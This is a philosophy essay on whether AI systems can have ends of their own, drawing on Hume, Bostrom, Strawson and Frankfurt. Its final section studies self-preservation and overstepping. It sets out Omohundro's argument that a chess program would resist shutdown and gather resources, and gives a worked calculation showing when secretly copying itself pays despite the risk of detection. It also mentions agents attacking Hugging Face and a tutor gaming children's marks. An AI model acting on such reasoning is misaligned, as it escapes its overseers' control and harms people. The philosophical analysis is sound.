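David Hume would have rejected the link between a limit on rules and a limit on choosing ends. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that reason can discover facts and find means, while the passions supply ends. He thought that preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger would not be contrary to reason. On this view, a father may learn by reason that his daughter misses him, but this moves him because he loves her. If he were worse at noticing how she felt, he would be a clumsy parent, but he would still have ends.

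Whether the norms of practical reason can help us reflect critically on our ends is still one of the main questions in the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*. In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that the choice of means can be more or less rational but ends cannot. He adds that its plausibility depends on what we count as an end. On his account, something is dear to a person if she would be pleased when she fully and vividly imagined it, at least when she was calm and sober. People can be wrong about what is dear to them. A father might believe that his daughter's excellent marks are dear to him, but feel no pleasure when he imagines them.

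Fehige can therefore accept much of what Wiggins calls specifying an end without holding that reason chooses ends. On this account, ends also depend on pleasure and displeasure, so a program that felt neither would have no ends of its own, even if it could find everything relevant to anyone else's. This would be a limit on machines, but not one that results from their following rules.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar separation to AI in 2012. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. His best-known example is a highly intelligent machine that uses its abilities to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system might not have enough memory for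 a complicated goal. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so we cannot infer from it what goals any actual system will have or whether they will be its own.

The paperclip example makes the thesis look easier to defend than it is, because anyone can recognise a paperclip. Even understanding what being a good parent requires takes a lot of skill, but a person can understand this without wanting to be a good parent. A salesman might notice as quickly as a friend would that a widower is lonely and would welcome company, and use this to sell him insurance.

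McDowell would deny that the salesman and the friend see the same thing. He believes that anyone who sees a situation exactly as a virtuous person does will act virtuously, and that someone who acts otherwise has a clouded or unfocused appreciation of it. If he is right, a full grasp of what matters brings good ends with it, and the orthogonality thesis is false for this kind of insight. McDowell knows that opponents will accuse him of building a desire into a perception, and the salesman's case supports them. The salesman can predict what the widower will say and do as well as the friend can, so he seems to lack concern, not information. Even if we reserve the word "see" for people who care, a program could have the salesman's skill, which is what tests of relevance measure.

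### Nobody chooses their first ends

If a program has to choose its ends before they count as its own, we should ask whether people pass the same test. In 1994 the philosopher Galen Strawson published an argument that they cannot pass it all the way down. Applied to ends, it goes as follows:

1. To choose an end for a reason, a person needs some preference or standard to choose by.
2. If she also chose that standard for a reason, she needed an earlier one.
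3. Nobody has made an infinite series of such choices.
4. Therefore, everyone's choices ultimately rest on preferences or standards that they did not choose for a reason.

Strawson used the argument to deny that anyone is ultimately responsible for what they do. The father may have chosen to have a child because he wanted a family. He may also have chosen to want a family, perhaps because he feared being lonely, but he did not choose that fear.

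Picking a first end for no reason doesn't help, since a person might as well draw it from a hat. A more realistic answer is that people replace their ends gradually. By fifty, a woman might have given up every end she had at ten, each time because it conflicted with others she still held. This does not stop the regress, because she judged her first replacement by ends she had not chosen. But it describes what people can do well enough, and revising standing goals is one of the five grades of goal-setting. Strawson's argument gives no reason to think that a program could not do it too.

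This does not refute Jaeger's main argument, because he says only that an organism's first goal comes from its own organisation, not that the organism chooses it. But he also says that algorithms cannot freely set their own goals because their instructions, data and computing environment all come from outside. A child's genes, native language and upbringing also come from outside, so, as with Dennett's survival robot, an outside source is not enough to show that a program's goals are not its own.

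### Ends one endorses

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) proposes a test that does not depend on where a desire came from. It compares three addicts who crave a drug. The first also wants to stop, and he wants that desire to move him. When the craving moves him instead, he feels defeated by it. The second is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has desires but does not care which of them moves him. Frankfurt thought that animals and very young children are wantons.

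The second addict's desire is his own in a way that the first addict's is not, although the same drug may have caused both. Frankfurt later argued that people often cannot choose what they care about, such as when a parent loves a child. A father does not choose to love his daughter and cannot stop by deciding to, but he does not wish he were free of that love. This is a convincing sense in which an end can be one's own, and Strawson's regress does not undermine it.

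Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only another desire. If the father's wish to be at home needs his endorsement before it is really his, the endorsement seems to need endorsing too. Frankfurt eventually answered that the series of endorsements stops when a person is satisfied, meaning that he has no wish to change his state of mind. A harder problem is that someone could brainwash the father into a new ambition and into full satisfaction with it. Frankfurt accepted that the ambition would then be the father's own. Many philosophers find this implausible. But anyone who rejects it because of how the father acquired the ambition has to explain which histories are acceptable, since nobody chose their upbringing.

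Jaeger's bacterium has a goal of its own under the argument about life, because it makes itself, but it fails Frankfurt's test because it has no attitude to that goal. The autotelic agents in the previous section also look like wantons, because they have no attitude to the rule that picks their goals.

A machine might be able to endorse an end, since nothing in Frankfurt's structure of desires obviously requires a living body. The machine would need to represent its own goals, favour some of them over others, and let this affect which ones it acted on. If it said "I endorse being helpful", that would be poor evidence of endorsement, because training can produce that sentence directly. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models object to having their strong preferences reversed, which is better evidence, but the models were answering questions about imaginary futures.

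Better evidence could come from giving a system a chance to remove a tendency it has said it does not want, when removing it would somewhat hurt performance on the current task. A smoker who throws away her cigarettes does something similar. The system should also remove the tendency when it would not affect the system's score, since otherwise the system might only be pursuing the score more efficiently. Someone who thinks endorsement requires feeling would still not accept this result, but that objection, like Fehige's account, is about feeling, not rules.

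### Whether a system without its own ends is harmless

Jaeger concludes from his argument that an autonomous general AI is extremely unlikely to escape the environment its makers set up, because algorithms have no goals of their own. He thinks the danger of AI lies instead in how people use narrow systems and in what those systems do to human behaviour. He calls regulation urgent, and he agrees with Dennett that counterfeit people are at least as serious a problem as counterfeit money.

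In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued against this kind of reassurance in *The Basic AI Drives*. He thought that without special precautions, a robot whose only goal was to win at chess would resist being switched off, try to copy itself to other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Each of these would help it win more games. Bostrom argued similarly in 2012 that very different final goals can give a capable system the same reasons to preserve itself and gain resources.

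Suppose a program has the goal of winning as many games as possible. It predicts that it will play 1,000 more and win 60% of them, or 600. If it secretly copied itself to a second computer, it could play twice as many games and win 1,200. A 10% chance that someone would notice immediately and shut down both copies lowers the expected number to 1,080. Copying itself is still the better plan, and would be until the chance of discovery reached 50%. The calculation is the same whether or not the goal is the program's own. An engineer gave it the goal, and it might drop the goal without any loss to itself if someone rewrote its code.

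The calculation also assumes that the program's goal is to win as many games as possible, not just one, and that it has information that it could be copied or switched off and can act on that information. Ordinary chess programs consider only moves on the board, so they are harmless however well they play. Omohundro's robot is dangerous because it treats the off switch and other people's computers as relevant to chess. The danger therefore depends much more on how well a system finds what is relevant to its goal than on where the goal came from.

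Jaeger could also defend his conclusion by arguing that if algorithms are bad at finding what is relevant in a large world, they may never be competent enough to escape. He does say that they will rely on people to mediate their effects on the world for the foreseeable future. But this is a forecast about ability, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents counts against it. The agents were probably trying to get a high score, a goal that came entirely from their training. Jaeger could fairly reply that they were not a general intelligence by his definition and that people remain responsible for them, but neither point makes the attack less harmful.

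Being unable to codify good judgement is also dangerous. If nobody can write down what being a good parent requires, no designer can write it down as a machine's goal. A designer might choose something measurable instead, such as a child's marks, and a capable tutoring system could then raise the marks by making the child miserable. Training a system on examples of good judgement might avoid this. But the system would contain no principles for anyone to read, so people would have to test what it had learned, and it might still go wrong in a situation the tests did not cover.

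Whether an end is the system's own may still affect what people can do about it. If the chess program protects itself only to win, it has no reason to do so after its last game. Its operators could also give it a different goal, though Omohundro expected such a program to resist this, because it would win fewer games if its goal changed. A machine whose final end was to keep existing would have a reason to resist shutdown whatever its job was. Some researchers want to make robots precarious so that they have something at stake, and those robots would be the most likely to have that reason.
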